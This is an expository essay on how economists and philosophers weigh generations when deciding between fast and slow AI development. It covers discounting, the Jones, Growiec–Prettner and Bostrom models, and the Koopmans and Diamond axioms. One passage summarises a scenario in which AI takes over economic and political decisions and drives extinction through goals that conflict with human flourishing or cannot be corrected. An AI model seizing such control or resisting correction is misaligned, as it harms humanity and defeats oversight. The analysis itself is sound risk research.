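# Alternatives to discounted utilitarianism for weighing generations under AI risk

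## The choice between fast and slow AI development, and the standard way to score it

Discounted utilitarianism is the rule economists most often use to compare policies that affect people living at different times. An analyst gives each generation's welfare a fixed fraction of the weight given to the generation before, then adds up the weighted welfare, so welfare counts for less the later it comes. Almost all economists who work on climate change use some version of this rule. Analysts can also use it to score a newer choice, between developing artificial intelligence (AI) quickly and developing it slowly. Fast development may make people richer sooner, but it may also end humanity. How heavily the risk of extinction should weigh against the earlier wealth depends a great deal on how one adds up welfare across generations, and there are several alternatives to discounted utilitarianism.

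The pace of AI is already a political question. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. In November, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would include a wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a much stronger model may help build its successors. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

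### Welfare streams and the discounted sum

The comparison starts from welfare streams, which list the welfare levels of successive generations as u₁, u₂, and so on. A generation is all the people of one 25-year period. It counts as one unit of constant size, so the comparison ignores inequality among people alive at the same time. Welfare of 0 marks a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding. The levels measure how well lives go, not how much money people have. If a second car adds less to a life than the first did, the levels already reflect that.

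A criterion is a rule that ranks welfare streams, or lotteries over them. Discounted utilitarianism ranks them by the sum

u₁ + βu₂ + β²u₃ + β³u₄ + …

where β, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Economists often quote a yearly discount rate δ instead, which corresponds to a yearly factor of 1/(1 + δ). When β is 0.6 per generation, the second generation's welfare counts at 60% of its face value, the third's at 36% and the fifth's at 13%.

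With this factor, an endless stream with the same level u throughout has a finite total, u/(1 − β). Without it, an endless stream of 10s and an endless stream of 20s would both add up to infinity, so comparing their sums could not distinguish them. Roemer (2009), in *The ethics of distribution in a warming planet*, suggests that many economists discount because it yields a unique answer, and compares them to someone who looks for a lost ring under the street lamp because it is the only place light enough to see.

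β can be set below 1 because of pure time preference, which gives welfare less weight only because it comes later, or because of extinction discounting, which gives later welfare less weight only because the people concerned may never exist. The formula represents both with the same β, so two economists can argue over its value while meaning different things by it.

### Why later welfare might count for less

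The classic objection to pure time preference comes from the paper that founded this branch of economics, Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save, and counted later enjoyments equally with earlier ones. He wrote that discounting them is "ethically indefensible" and comes merely from a weak imagination, though a later part of the paper works out the discounted case. But under equal treatment, the paper's illustrative figures imply that a family with £500 a year ought to save about £300, far more than anyone would normally suggest. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, raises the similar worry that, because future people so outnumber present ones, trivial benefits to them could outweigh large and certain losses today.

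Ramsey assumes that the community goes on forever and that no misfortune destroys its savings. His objection therefore applies to pure time preference, not to discounting for the risk of extinction. Mintz-Woo, who defends discounting for probability, sees no conflict with Ramsey for that reason.

Roemer, an economist at Yale, sorts the defences of the discounted sum into three groups.

One argument treats society as a single long-lived consumer. People are impatient about their own lives, so somebody with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 would swap a unit of enjoyment next year for slightly more than 0.9 of a unit now. If generations resemble the years of one life, then β reflects that person's impatience. Roemer groups this with a closely related argument about an altruistic parent. Suppose a parent's overall welfare U₁ equals the parent's own standard of living u₁ plus β times the overall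 welfare of an only child, U₂. The child feels the same way about the next child, so U₂ = u₂ + βU₃, and substitution gives U₁ = u₁ + βu₂ + β²U₃. Repeating the substitution indefinitely produces the discounted sum.

Roemer finds neither version convincing, because both maximise the welfare of the first generation alone. If today's parents care little about their children, every later generation counts for little. Roemer quotes the economist Partha Dasgupta, who doubts that a succession of generations adds up in the same way as a lifetime, but holds that assuming it does "helps enormously" in practice. This defends the assumption as convenient, but gives later generations no reason to accept the result.

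A more abstract defence of discounting starts from axioms. Peter Diamond and Tjalling Koopmans proved that a preference for earlier welfare follows from seemingly harmless requirements on how to rank infinite streams of welfare. Roemer doubts that anyone's intuitions extend far enough to endorse such requirements, and adds that the theorems don't determine the size of the discount rate.

The remaining defence is the uncertain existence of later generations, and it is the one that Roemer accepts, at least for somebody who is a utilitarian to begin with. Suppose that each generation has the same probability p of being the last, whatever happened before it. History then lasts exactly T generations with probability p(1 − p)ᵀ⁻¹, that is, T − 1 escapes followed by one failure. Take an evaluator who would simply add up welfare if the length of history were known, and who maximises the expected value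 of that total. The expected total is

p·u₁ + p(1 − p)·(u₁ + u₂) + p(1 − p)²·(u₁ + u₂ + u₃) + …

Now collect the terms generation by generation. The first generation's welfare appears in every bracket, and the probabilities of all the brackets add up to 1, so u₁ has a weight of 1. The second generation's welfare is missing only from the first bracket, which has probability p, so u₂ has a weight of 1 − p. The third generation exists only if history survives two draws, which gives u₃ a weight of (1 − p)². The expected total is therefore

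u₁ + (1 − p)u₂ + (1 − p)²u₃ + …

and this is the discounted sum with β = 1 − p.

The evaluator in this derivation cares equally about every generation that exists, and gives distant generations less weight only because they are less likely to exist. β therefore depends on a fact, the probability of extinction, rather than on taste, though that probability may be hard to estimate. But the derivation holds only if p is the same whichever path society chooses. Roemer assumes this for simplicity and calls the assumption "highly unreasonable". It is false for a choice about the pace of AI, since the reason for going slowly is to lower the probability of extinction.

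### Stern's rate and Nordhaus's rate

Climate economists have already argued over how much the choice of justification for discounting matters. Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate change for the British government, discounted welfare at 0.1% a year and gave possible extinction as the only reason. William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of the climate, used 1.5%. Roemer calculates that welfare a century from now keeps 90% of its weight at Stern's rate and 22% at Nordhaus's. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2007) argued that Stern's case for sharp and immediate cuts in emissions depends "decisively" on the near-zero rate, combined with a particular way of turning consumption into welfare.

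Nordhaus derives his 1.5% from market interest rates, using an equation that goes back to Ramsey. If one long-lived consumer saves optimally, the interest rate r roughly equals δ + ηg, where g is the growth rate of consumption and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as the consumer gets richer. With an interest rate of 5.5%, growth of 2% and an η of 2, δ is 1.5%. Martin Weitzman, another critic of Stern, started from an interest rate of 6% and arrived at a δ of 2%. Roemer objects that this procedure makes sense only if the long-lived consumer is a good model of a succession of generations, but concedes that nobody could prove there is no other justification.

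Stern's critics also objected on political grounds that economists have no authority to overrule the preferences people reveal when they save and borrow. Nordhaus wrote that Stern's review "takes the lofty vantage point of the world social planner", and Weitzman spoke of philosopher-kings. Broome (2025), in *Philosophy protects the climate*, replies that the critics also rely on an ethical theory when they take the discount rate from financial markets, and that it is not a good one. Broome seems to be right, because people who do not exist yet cannot save or borrow, so interest rates reflect their welfare only as far as people alive today care about it.

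In *Intergenerational and international equity in a warming planet*, Roemer (2011) also sees the dispute as one about justification, though it looks like one about a number. He converts Stern's 0.1% a year into a factor of 0.975 per 25-year generation.

### The running example

A small example lets us compare criteria on the same numbers. Its figures are chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates about actual AI systems.

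| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Every later generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow path | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Fast path, no catastrophe (probability 1 − q) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Fast path, catastrophe (probability q) | 5 | nobody | nobody |

Under slow development, the first generation goes without the gains from AI, and every later generation enjoys them. Under fast development, the first generation enjoys them too, unless AI causes a catastrophe. A catastrophe leaves the first generation worse off than it would have been under slow development and causes human extinction.

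Some of the simplifications favour the fast path and others the slow one. Going slowly halves the welfare the first generation could have had, a far greater loss than anyone would suffer from a 90-day wait. But the slow path also carries no AI risk, which no real policy could guarantee. The example also takes q as given. Amodei rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because the choices of developers and governments change the odds. The example allows only one such choice, between the two paths.

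For the discounted benchmark, let β be 0.6 per generation. That is about 2% a year, close to Weitzman's rate. The slow path scores

10 + 20 × (0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + …) = 10 + 20 × 1.5 = 40.

The fast path scores 20/(1 − 0.6) = 50 if all goes well and 5 if it does not, so its expected score is

50(1 − q) + 5q = 50 − 45q.

The two paths tie when 50 − 45q = 40, at q = 10/45, or 22.2%. This is the break-even risk, the highest probability of catastrophe at which a criterion still ranks the fast path at least as high as the slow path. A discounted utilitarian with this β would accept a chance of human extinction greater than one in five to double the welfare of a single generation.

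The breakdown of the slow path's score of 40 explains why the figure is so high. The first generation contributes 10, which leaves 30 for the rest of human history, only as much as one and a half generations would score at full weight. Generations two to five contribute about 26 of that 30, and the endless generations after them contribute less than 4 in total.

Extinction risk alone would justify a discount factor of 0.6 only if each generation had a 40% chance of being the last, in which case humanity could expect to survive for two and a half generations, including the present one. Stern's rate implies a chance of about 2.5% per generation. By that estimate, nearly all the discounting in the benchmark is pure time preference, which Ramsey called indefensible.

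The same calculation works for any discount factor β. The fast path's advantage when all goes well is always 10, because the paths then differ only in the first generation, and the break-even risk is 10 / (20/(1 − β) − 5).

| Discount rate per year | Factor per generation | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Stern) | 0.975 | 1.3% |
| 1.5% (Nordhaus) | 0.69 | 16.8% |
| 2% (Weitzman) | 0.61 | 21.6% |
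| about 2.1% (the benchmark) | 0.6 | 22.2% |

Replacing Nordhaus's discount rate with Stern's cuts the acceptable risk roughly thirteenfold, even though the facts about AI stay the same. At the other extreme, a first generation that gave its successors no weight would accept a risk of up to 66.7%, and would refuse a higher one only because it could end up with 5 itself.

### Where the AI risk belongs, and two variants

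q should not be folded into β as one more extinction risk. Mintz-Woo permits discounting for the probability of an event only if the event comes from outside the model and, once it has happened, the choice of policy makes no difference to the value of what follows. Such events are equally likely under every policy, so a discount factor can account for them without the analyst having to model them. An asteroid impact would qualify. The AI catastrophe does not, because its probability is q on the fast path and zero on the slow path, and putting q into a common β would penalize the slow path for a danger that it avoids. Roemer's more general principle, that ethical judgements belong in the criterion and facts about the world belong in the description of the paths, leads to the same conclusion.

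Two variants of the example each change one feature. In the late catastrophe, the doomed generation gets 15 instead of 5, as it might if disaster struck only after some years of AI-driven prosperity. That is more than the 10 it would get on the slow path, so this outcome is worse than going slowly only because no generations follow. The fast path's expected score becomes 50 − 35q, and the break-even risk rises to 28.6%.

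The background hazard adds a 2.5% chance on both paths that each generation will be the last, from causes unrelated to the choice. If AI does not end human history first, humanity can expect to last 1/0.025 = 40 generations, or a thousand years. This hazard does belong in the discount factor, along with pure time preference, so the combined factor is 0.6 × 0.975 = 0.585. The slow path now scores 38.2, and the fast path scores 48.2 if AI causes no catastrophe. This puts the break-even risk at 23.2%, one percentage point above the benchmark. The hazard reduces an endless future to an expected thousand years but barely changes the break-even risk, because a factor of 0.6 already gave the lost generations almost no weight.

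## How published AI models weigh growth against extinction

Economists and philosophers have modeled the choice between fast and slow AI development in more detail than the running example does. Each model scores possible futures with a formula, which in most models is a form of discounted utilitarianism. An analyst who wants to try another criterion must first identify that formula, the value it assigns to extinction, and which people it counts.

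The papers use different letters for the same quantities. Here, as in Ramsey's equation, δ is the discount rate, η is the speed at which extra consumption loses value, and g is growth. The yearly chance of extinction is h.

### Why a ceiling on welfare lowers the acceptable risk

The usual starting point is *The AI Dilemma* (2024), in which Stanford economist Charles Jones asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. The figures below come from the 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*.

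In the simpler of Jones's two models, society chooses for how many years, T, to run an AI that speeds up growth. Consumption per person rises from c₀ to c₀eᵍᵀ, and humanity survives with probability e⁻ʰᵀ. The survivors keep the higher consumption forever, while extinction scores 0. With N people and a yearly welfare of u(c) from consumption c, the expected score is

e⁻ʰᵀ × N × u(c₀eᵍᵀ) / δ

The discount rate δ divides the whole expression, so it doesn't affect the best T. A lower δ raises the value of a richer future and the loss from extinction in the same proportion. Every generation gains from speed in this model. In the running example only the first generation did, so moving from Nordhaus's rate to Stern's cut the acceptable risk thirteenfold.

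The best policy is to run the AI until a year of life is worth g/h years of consumption, where g is the yearly growth rate the AI brings and h is the yearly chance that it causes extinction. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States today is worth about 6 years of consumption, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000. If the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction each year, g/h is 10, and the AI should run until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption.

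How long that takes depends on η. If η is 1, so that welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, consumption must grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of one in three. If η is 2, consumption needs to rise by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a risk of 4%. If the AI is twice as dangerous, g/h is 5, which is below 6, so society should not run it at all for either value of η.

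Welfare has an upper limit when η is above 1. With η at 2 and today's consumption set to 1, Jones's welfare function is 7 − 1/c. People today have a welfare of 6, and no increase in consumption can raise it above 7, while extinction would reduce it to 0.

Jones's other model treats the risk as a single gamble at the start. Society scores each path by the discounted sum of everyone's welfare, including that of people not yet born, and adopts the AI if the score with AI, multiplied by the chance of survival, exceeds the score without it. Births raise the weight of later years and deaths lower it, so the effective discount rate is δ − b + m, where b is the birth rate and m the mortality rate. Jones sets this effective rate at 2%. With η at 2, ordinary growth of 2% a year scores 325 per person alive at the start, and growth of 10% scores 341.7. The break-even risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. An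 AI that made everyone infinitely rich overnight would score 350, which raises the break-even risk only to 7.1%.

| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The last column is much higher because it includes longer lives. Each additional year of life is worth 6 or more, whereas additional wealth can add at most 1 to a year someone would have lived anyway.

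Longer lives also reverse the usual effect of discounting. If AI does not reduce mortality, the break-even risk for infinite consumption falls towards zero as the effective discount rate does. But when Jones lowers the rate and also lets AI halve mortality, the break-even risk exceeds 90%, even with η at 3. This is partly because the example holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality permanently speeds up population growth. Jones therefore adds an example with a fixed number of births a year, in which doubling the length of life justifies a risk of up to 50%. In both examples, a successful AI leaves more people alive at any one time, which the criterion counts as a gain.

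Generations that never exist add nothing to Jones's sum, so a 10% chance of extinction counts as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people feel otherwise and that their view could lead to more cautious thresholds.

Neither model includes the option of waiting for safer AI. Houlden (2024) adds that option in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, and in the results from corrected code dated August 2025, a pause is the best choice for some settings.

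### How far life today lies above zero

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach far stricter thresholds with a similar criterion. They score a future by

∫ e⁻ᵟᵗ M(t) u(C(t)) dt

where M(t) is the probability that humanity is still alive at time t and C(t) is consumption. Extinction again scores 0. They compare growth of 1.75% a year under human control with growth of 5% to 40% after AI has taken over economic and political decisions. The takeover may go wrong at once, because the AI's goals conflict with human flourishing, or later, because nobody can correct goals that were good to begin with.

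In one published model with η at 2, a discount rate of 3% and AI-driven growth of 30%, society should accept an immediate extinction risk only if it is below about 1 in 100,000. With η at 1, it should accept a risk of up to 45%.

Jones's threshold for an η of 2 is several per cent, and faster growth cannot explain the gap, since even infinite consumption justified only 7.1%. The gap arises because Growiec and Prettner set welfare to 0 at a subsistence level of consumption, which they define as 1. Their results imply a starting consumption of about 47,000, or 47,000 times subsistence. That is roughly what an American consumes in a year in dollars, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year. It also makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, against 6 in Jones's paper. Using 6 in their formula, with everything else unchanged, raises the break-even risk from 0.001% to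 7.8%. The 0.001% figure is therefore weak evidence about how much AI risk to accept.

They also calculate that, even if the takeover were certain to lead to extinction eventually, society should still go ahead as long as extinction came at least 379 years later. This is the same threshold in another form. At a 3% discount rate, everything after year 379 carries about one hundred-thousandth of the total weight. A planner using this criterion would therefore refuse a 1 in 50,000 chance of extinction today but accept certain extinction in four centuries.

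In this model too, whether patience raises or lowers the acceptable risk depends on η. With η at 1 and growth of 30%, lowering the discount rate from 5% to 0.2% raises the acceptable immediate risk from 34% to 88%, because faster growth benefits later generations without limit. With η at 2, the same change cuts the acceptable risk to about a sixth of its level at the 5% rate, because later generations would come close to the ceiling on utility even without faster growth.

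Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, a result that depends less on the zero point. Even with η at 1, a society that already had 30% AI-driven growth would give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, it would still give up about 80%. An economy growing that fast would make up an 87.5% cut in about seven years, so the sacrifice is smaller than it sounds.

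The paper also sets out three versions of the objective: total welfare, average welfare, and a Rawlsian version, named after the philosopher John Rawls, that counts only the welfare of the worst-off person. The Rawlsian version applies this test separately at each moment and then discounts over time as before. It would therefore favor redistributing income among people alive at the same time, but it does nothing to protect a poor generation from a rich one.

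### Which deaths belong in the discount rate

Both models mix the risk of extinction with other reasons for discounting. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) separates them by assuming that the risk of death is the only reason people discount. Each year, each person has a chance m of dying individually, and humanity has a chance h of dying out. The discount factor depends on whose welfare the evaluator is adding up.

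| Whose welfare | Yearly discount factor, constant population | Weight left after a century at that factor |
|---|---|---|
| One self-interested person | (1 − h)(1 − m) | 33% |
| A genetic lineage | (1 − h)(1 − m)¹⁻ᵅ | 55% |
| A family dynasty | 1 − h | 90% |
| Society | 1 − h in the long run | 90% |

The last column uses illustrative values of 0.1% for h, 1% for m and 0.5 for α. The exponent α accounts for a child carrying only about half of a parent's genes. In a dynasty or a society, births replace deaths, so individual mortality drops out and only extinction remains. This agrees with Roemer's derivation.

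The paradox of the title is that people who come to believe in a higher extinction risk should discount the future more, which gives them less reason to invest in preventing extinction. This is partly true. In the running example, the background hazard is 2.5% per generation, so humanity can expect to last 40 generations, and cutting the present generation's risk by one percentage point saves about 0.4 of a generation in expectation. If the hazard were 5%, the same cut would save half as much.

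But the argument fails for a project that removes the added danger. Cutting the chance of extinction from 5% back to 2.5% per generation would double the expected length of humanity's future. Growiec and Prettner allow this exception when people believe the project will work. Mintz-Woo's rule against discounting for risks that depend on the policy leads to the same conclusion. The paradox is therefore no reason to care less about an AI catastrophe that the slow path would avoid.

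### When standing still is dangerous

In the running example, the slow path carries no AI risk, and in Jones's models, not using AI is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that stagnation is not safe if any risky technology already exists. Technological development can then lower risk by producing technical solutions sooner and by making society rich enough to spend more on safety. The growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth increases both consumption and the chance of survival.

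In the first model in the 2024 draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. If a society stops advancing at any level, it faces the same risk every year, and even a small risk eventually leads to catastrophe. At 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting 5,000 years is under 1%. A society that keeps advancing passes through each level once, and spends less time there the faster it moves. If a dangerous stage has a risk of 1% a year and lasts 50 years, the chance of surviving it is 61%. Moving twice as fast raises that to 78%.

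This helps only if safer levels lie ahead. The draft's second model gives a reason to expect them. In it, a planner divides the economy's potential between consumption and safety, and discounts the future at any rate the analyst chooses. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they spend more on safety. Risk rises and then falls if the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough.

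Developing new technologies may also be dangerous, whatever happens once they exist. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, faster development only brings the same risks forward. But if running many experiments at once makes each more dangerous, faster development adds to the risk. The safest growth rate is then finite, but above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger, according to a passage from the 2025 version reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

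The argument is a good reason to include a background hazard on the slow path. It is a weaker reason to speed up AI in particular, because the main result concerns accelerating all technology together. The 2024 draft gives a counterexample in which the danger grows with technology while safety measures improve on a fixed timetable. Humanity's probability of survival is 14% if technology grows with the square root of time, and zero if it grows with time to the power of 1.5. Speeding up AI development without speeding up AI safety looks more like the counterexample than the main result.

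Trammell and Aschenbrenner model a planner who maximises discounted welfare, but they judge the outcome by the probability that no catastrophe ever happens. That probability doesn't depend on how many generations live before a catastrophe, so extinction next year counts the same as extinction in a million years.

### Counting only people alive today

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers only the interests of people who already exist, not those of future generations. Bostrom calls this a person-affecting perspective. The paper's basic criterion is existing people's expected remaining years of life, with no discounting.

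Bostrom assumes that people today have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans, could hold everyone's mortality at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately gives people more expected years of life than never launching it if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the probability that it kills everyone. The break-even risk is 97%, or 33% if success adds only 20 years to the 40.

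The 97% is well above the 66.7% that a first generation indifferent to its successors would accept in the running example, because the potential gain is 35 times as many years of life. Jones's result about mortality is consistent with this, since both papers measure gains in lifespan and losses from extinction in the same units.

When waiting is possible, the best policy becomes more cautious. Each year of delay makes AI safer, but about 2.5% of the people alive today die that year, before they can benefit. Waiting is better for today's population as long as another year of safety work saves more of them than die during that year. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom's formula implies launching once the risk has fallen to 18.6%. That takes eight months from a starting risk of 20% and a little over nine years from 50%.

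In Bostrom's model, discounting favours a later launch if AI only lengthens life, because most of the added years are far away, but it can favour an earlier launch if AI also makes life much better. Safety work may go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so in many versions of the model the best policy is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

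Prioritarian weighting, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, shortens the wait further. Poor, ill or old people have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and the ill and the old are also less able to wait. Bostrom admits that this depends on what makes someone badly off. If life beyond about 70 adds little, the young have the most to lose, and the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that extra years seem less valuable now mainly because old age brings illness and loss, which AI might cure.

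The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations and most of what living people want. Many living people care about what happens after their deaths, and Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand years of life. He argues that a decision this large needs the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, a requirement Bostrom never mentions. He also suspects a rhetorical manoeuvre that lets Bostrom promote haste and, if challenged, say that the paper merely explores one perspective.

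The paper states that its analysis implies no particular policy. In an online discussion of it, Bostrom said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view and is worth working out separately. He also argued that governments act more as if they were serving existing citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. He responded to the point that people care about their children by saying that they also care about their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch.

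These replies justify doing the calculation, but they don't make 97% a sensible guide for people who care about their descendants at all. One critic in the same discussion proposed assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the case above with an initial risk of 50%, that modest sacrifice lengthens the wait from about nine years to nearly 20 and cuts the risk at launch from 18.6% to about 6%.

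Another critic pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom lets x stand for the share of humanity that dies. On that reading, killing 97% of people so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years passes the test, because 3% of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40. Others complained that the paper gives too little attention to extending life without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer.

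### Changing the criterion without rebuilding the model

| Model | What the criterion measures | Value of extinction | People counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Discounted expected welfare | 0 from then on | Everyone who ever lives |
| Growiec and Prettner, *The Economics of p(doom)* | Discounted expected welfare | 0 from then on | The average person at each date |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Chance of avoiding catastrophe, under a planner who discounts | Equally bad at any date | No individuals |
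| Bostrom, basic version | Expected years of life, undiscounted | No further years | People alive today |

For a single gamble, the models of Jones, Growiec and Prettner, and Bostrom share a structure with the running example. Let S be the score of the slow path, F the score of the fast path if all goes well, and E the score if it ends in extinction. For any criterion that maximises an expected score, the break-even risk is

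(F − S) / (F − E)

The running example gives (50 − 40)/(50 − 5), or 22.2%, and Bostrom's figures give (1,400 − 40)/1,400, or 97%. An analyst can recalculate only these scores and leave a model's assumptions about growth and mortality unchanged.

The easiest part of the model to change is the value of extinction, E. Jones sets it to 0, so extinction is bad only because future welfare is lost. Someone who thinks extinction would also be a tragedy in itself can make E negative. Setting E to −325, as far below zero as the value of the ordinary future is above it, would lower Jones's break-even risk from 4.9% to 2.5% when η is 2 and growth is 10%.

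Replacing the objective takes more care. In the two economic models of a single gamble, survivors live forever, so removing the discount factor makes S and F infinite and the formula gives no answer. The analyst has to add a background hazard or use a criterion that can compare endless streams of utility. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model is easier to adapt because its path of risk does not depend on anyone's objective. In their second model, changing the planner's objective would also change how much society spends on safety, and therefore the risk.

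Bostrom's basic model does not discount, so the obvious change is to whom it counts. Suppose it counted everyone who will ever live, and the population stayed constant. Longer lives would then add nothing to the total, because each life of 1,400 years would replace many shorter ones. The total would depend on how long humanity lasts and how good life is, and not on individual mortality, which is also irrelevant for society in *The Paradox of Doom*. If AI made life no better and did not reduce other extinction risks, the acceptable risk would fall from 97% to zero. If it made life twice as good, the acceptable risk would be 50%.

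## Which requirements on a criterion cannot be met together

An analyst who gives up the discounted sum needs another criterion for comparing endless welfare streams. Since 1960, economists have listed properties that a good criterion should have, and they have proved that for several short, reasonable-looking lists, no criterion has every property on the list. The analyst therefore has to choose which property to give up.

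Most of the conflicts involve two requirements, anonymity and strong Pareto. Anonymity requires that swapping the welfare of two generations leaves the ranking unchanged. Strong Pareto requires that a welfare stream is better if some generation gains and none loses.

### How simple postulates lead to impatience

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, looked for a criterion that gives every endless stream a score. He imposed these postulates, along with a technical one that a best and a worst stream exist:

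- Continuity: a small change in a stream changes its score only slightly.
- Sensitivity: a change in the first generation's welfare alone can change the score.
- Separability: the ranking of two welfare levels for the first generation does not depend on the future that follows, and the ranking of two futures does not depend on the first generation's welfare.
- Stationarity: if two streams give the first generation the same welfare, deleting that generation and moving everyone else one place forward leaves the ranking unchanged.

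Koopmans proved that his axioms together imply a preference for earlier welfare, at least for broad classes of welfare streams, although none of them states that preference. *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity* (Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra, 2020) gives a short proof that uses continuity, stationarity and strong Pareto.

The slow path of the running example, (10, 20, 20, 20, …), illustrates the conflict. Swapping its first two levels gives (20, 10, 20, 20, …), and anonymity would make the two streams equally good. If the slow path is at least as good as the swapped stream, then by stationarity we can put another generation at 20 in front of both without changing their order, so (20, 10, 20, …) is at least as good as (20, 20, 10, 20, …). Repeating this step moves the 10 back as far as we like, and the slow path is at least as good as every stream in the series. As the 10 moves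 back, the score approaches that of an endless run of 20s, so the slow path would have to be at least as good as endless 20s. But by strong Pareto it is worse, so the swapped stream must be better than the slow path, which violates anonymity.

A distant 10 stops mattering for the following reason. Suppose welfare lies between 0 and 20, and each stream's score is the constant welfare level that would be equally good. If we start with any stream that scores below 20 and keep adding generations at 20 to the front, the score rises each time but cannot pass 20, so it approaches some level L. By continuity, adding a generation at 20 to the front of a constant stream at L leaves the score at L. This would violate strong Pareto if L were below 20, because the first generation would be better off and the rest would be no worse off. So L is 20, whatever the welfare of the distant generations.

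Asheim and colleagues explain the intuition by noting that a sensitive criterion gives some weight to the first generation, which leaves less for the rest, and that stationarity repeats this at every date. They also prove a harsher consequence, which the economist Graciela Chichilnisky calls dictatorship of the present. When a criterion with these three properties ranks one stream above another, and welfare in both settles down over time, the ranking depends only on what happens before some finite date. It would stay the same even if everyone after that date were miserable in the higher-ranked stream and blissful in the lower-ranked one.

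In the running example, the benchmark factor of 0.6 makes that date very early. Four generations at 20 followed by certain extinction score 43.5, counting the empty future as 0. The slow path lasts forever but scores only 40.

To get from impatience to the discounted sum, Koopmans needed a stronger form of separability, in which trade-offs between the first two generations do not depend on the welfare of anyone later. The ranking then follows the sum f₁(u₁) + f₂(u₂) + f₃(u₃) + …, with a separate term for each generation. Stationarity requires the terms from the second generation onwards to rank futures the same way as the whole sum. This is possible only if each term is a fixed multiple of the one before, apart from constants that don't affect the ranking, so f₂ = βf₁, f₃ = β²f₁ and so on. The multiple β must be below 1 for the scores of endless streams to stay finite and continuous. Lauwers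 (2014) points out in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* that the postulates leave both f₁ and β open.

### The postulate that critics reject

In *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden (2012) single out the strengthened part of separability, which they call Independent Present, as particularly questionable ethically. An example that Lauwers takes from Asheim shows the problem. It is rescaled here to the welfare levels of the running example.

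| | Sacrifice by generation 1 | No sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Rich future | (0, 15, 20, 20, …) | (5, 5, 20, 20, …) |
| Poor future | (0, 15, 5, 5, …) | (5, 5, 5, 5, …) |

In both rows, generation 1 gives up 5 so that generation 2 can gain 10. If later generations are rich, the sacrifice helps a generation that would otherwise be poorer than all of them, but if they are poor, it makes generation 2 the richest in history. One could reasonably approve of the first sacrifice and oppose the second, but Independent Present requires the same answer to both. Both sacrifices are improvements under discounted utilitarianism with a factor of 0.6, because the first two generations contribute 9 to the discounted total with the sacrifice and 8 without it.

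Koopmans did not regard independence between generations as realistic. According to Lauwers, he adopted it to make the problem easier to study. Some hybrid criteria drop this postulate to protect poorer future generations.

Giving up stationarity instead creates a practical problem. If planners at different dates all apply the same non-stationary rule to the future from their own date onwards, a later planner will sometimes want to abandon an earlier planner's plan, even though nothing unexpected has happened. The planners can avoid this only by letting the rule change with the date or depend on the past. Making the rule depend on the past has an odd result for maximin, which ranks streams by their worst-off generation. Once some generation has lived at level 5, all futures that stay above 5 count as equally good, because none of them can raise the lowest level in history.

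Koopmans shared Ramsey's ethical preference for treating generations alike, but thought the mathematics ruled it out. In his Nobel lecture he described the loss to distant generations from discounting as "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin." He was thinking of descendants who miss a permanently higher level of consumption. Lauwers notes that the sin may be much larger if decline follows growth. An AI catastrophe would be an extreme case of such a decline.

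### Diamond's conflict, and what counts as a small change

Koopmans's argument leaves open whether a ranking could satisfy anonymity without stationarity. *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (Diamond 1965) drops the stationarity postulate. Its central result, which Diamond credits to Yaari, is that no complete and transitive ranking can satisfy strong Pareto, anonymity and continuity together. A ranking is complete if it compares every pair of streams, and transitive if x is at least as good as z whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z.

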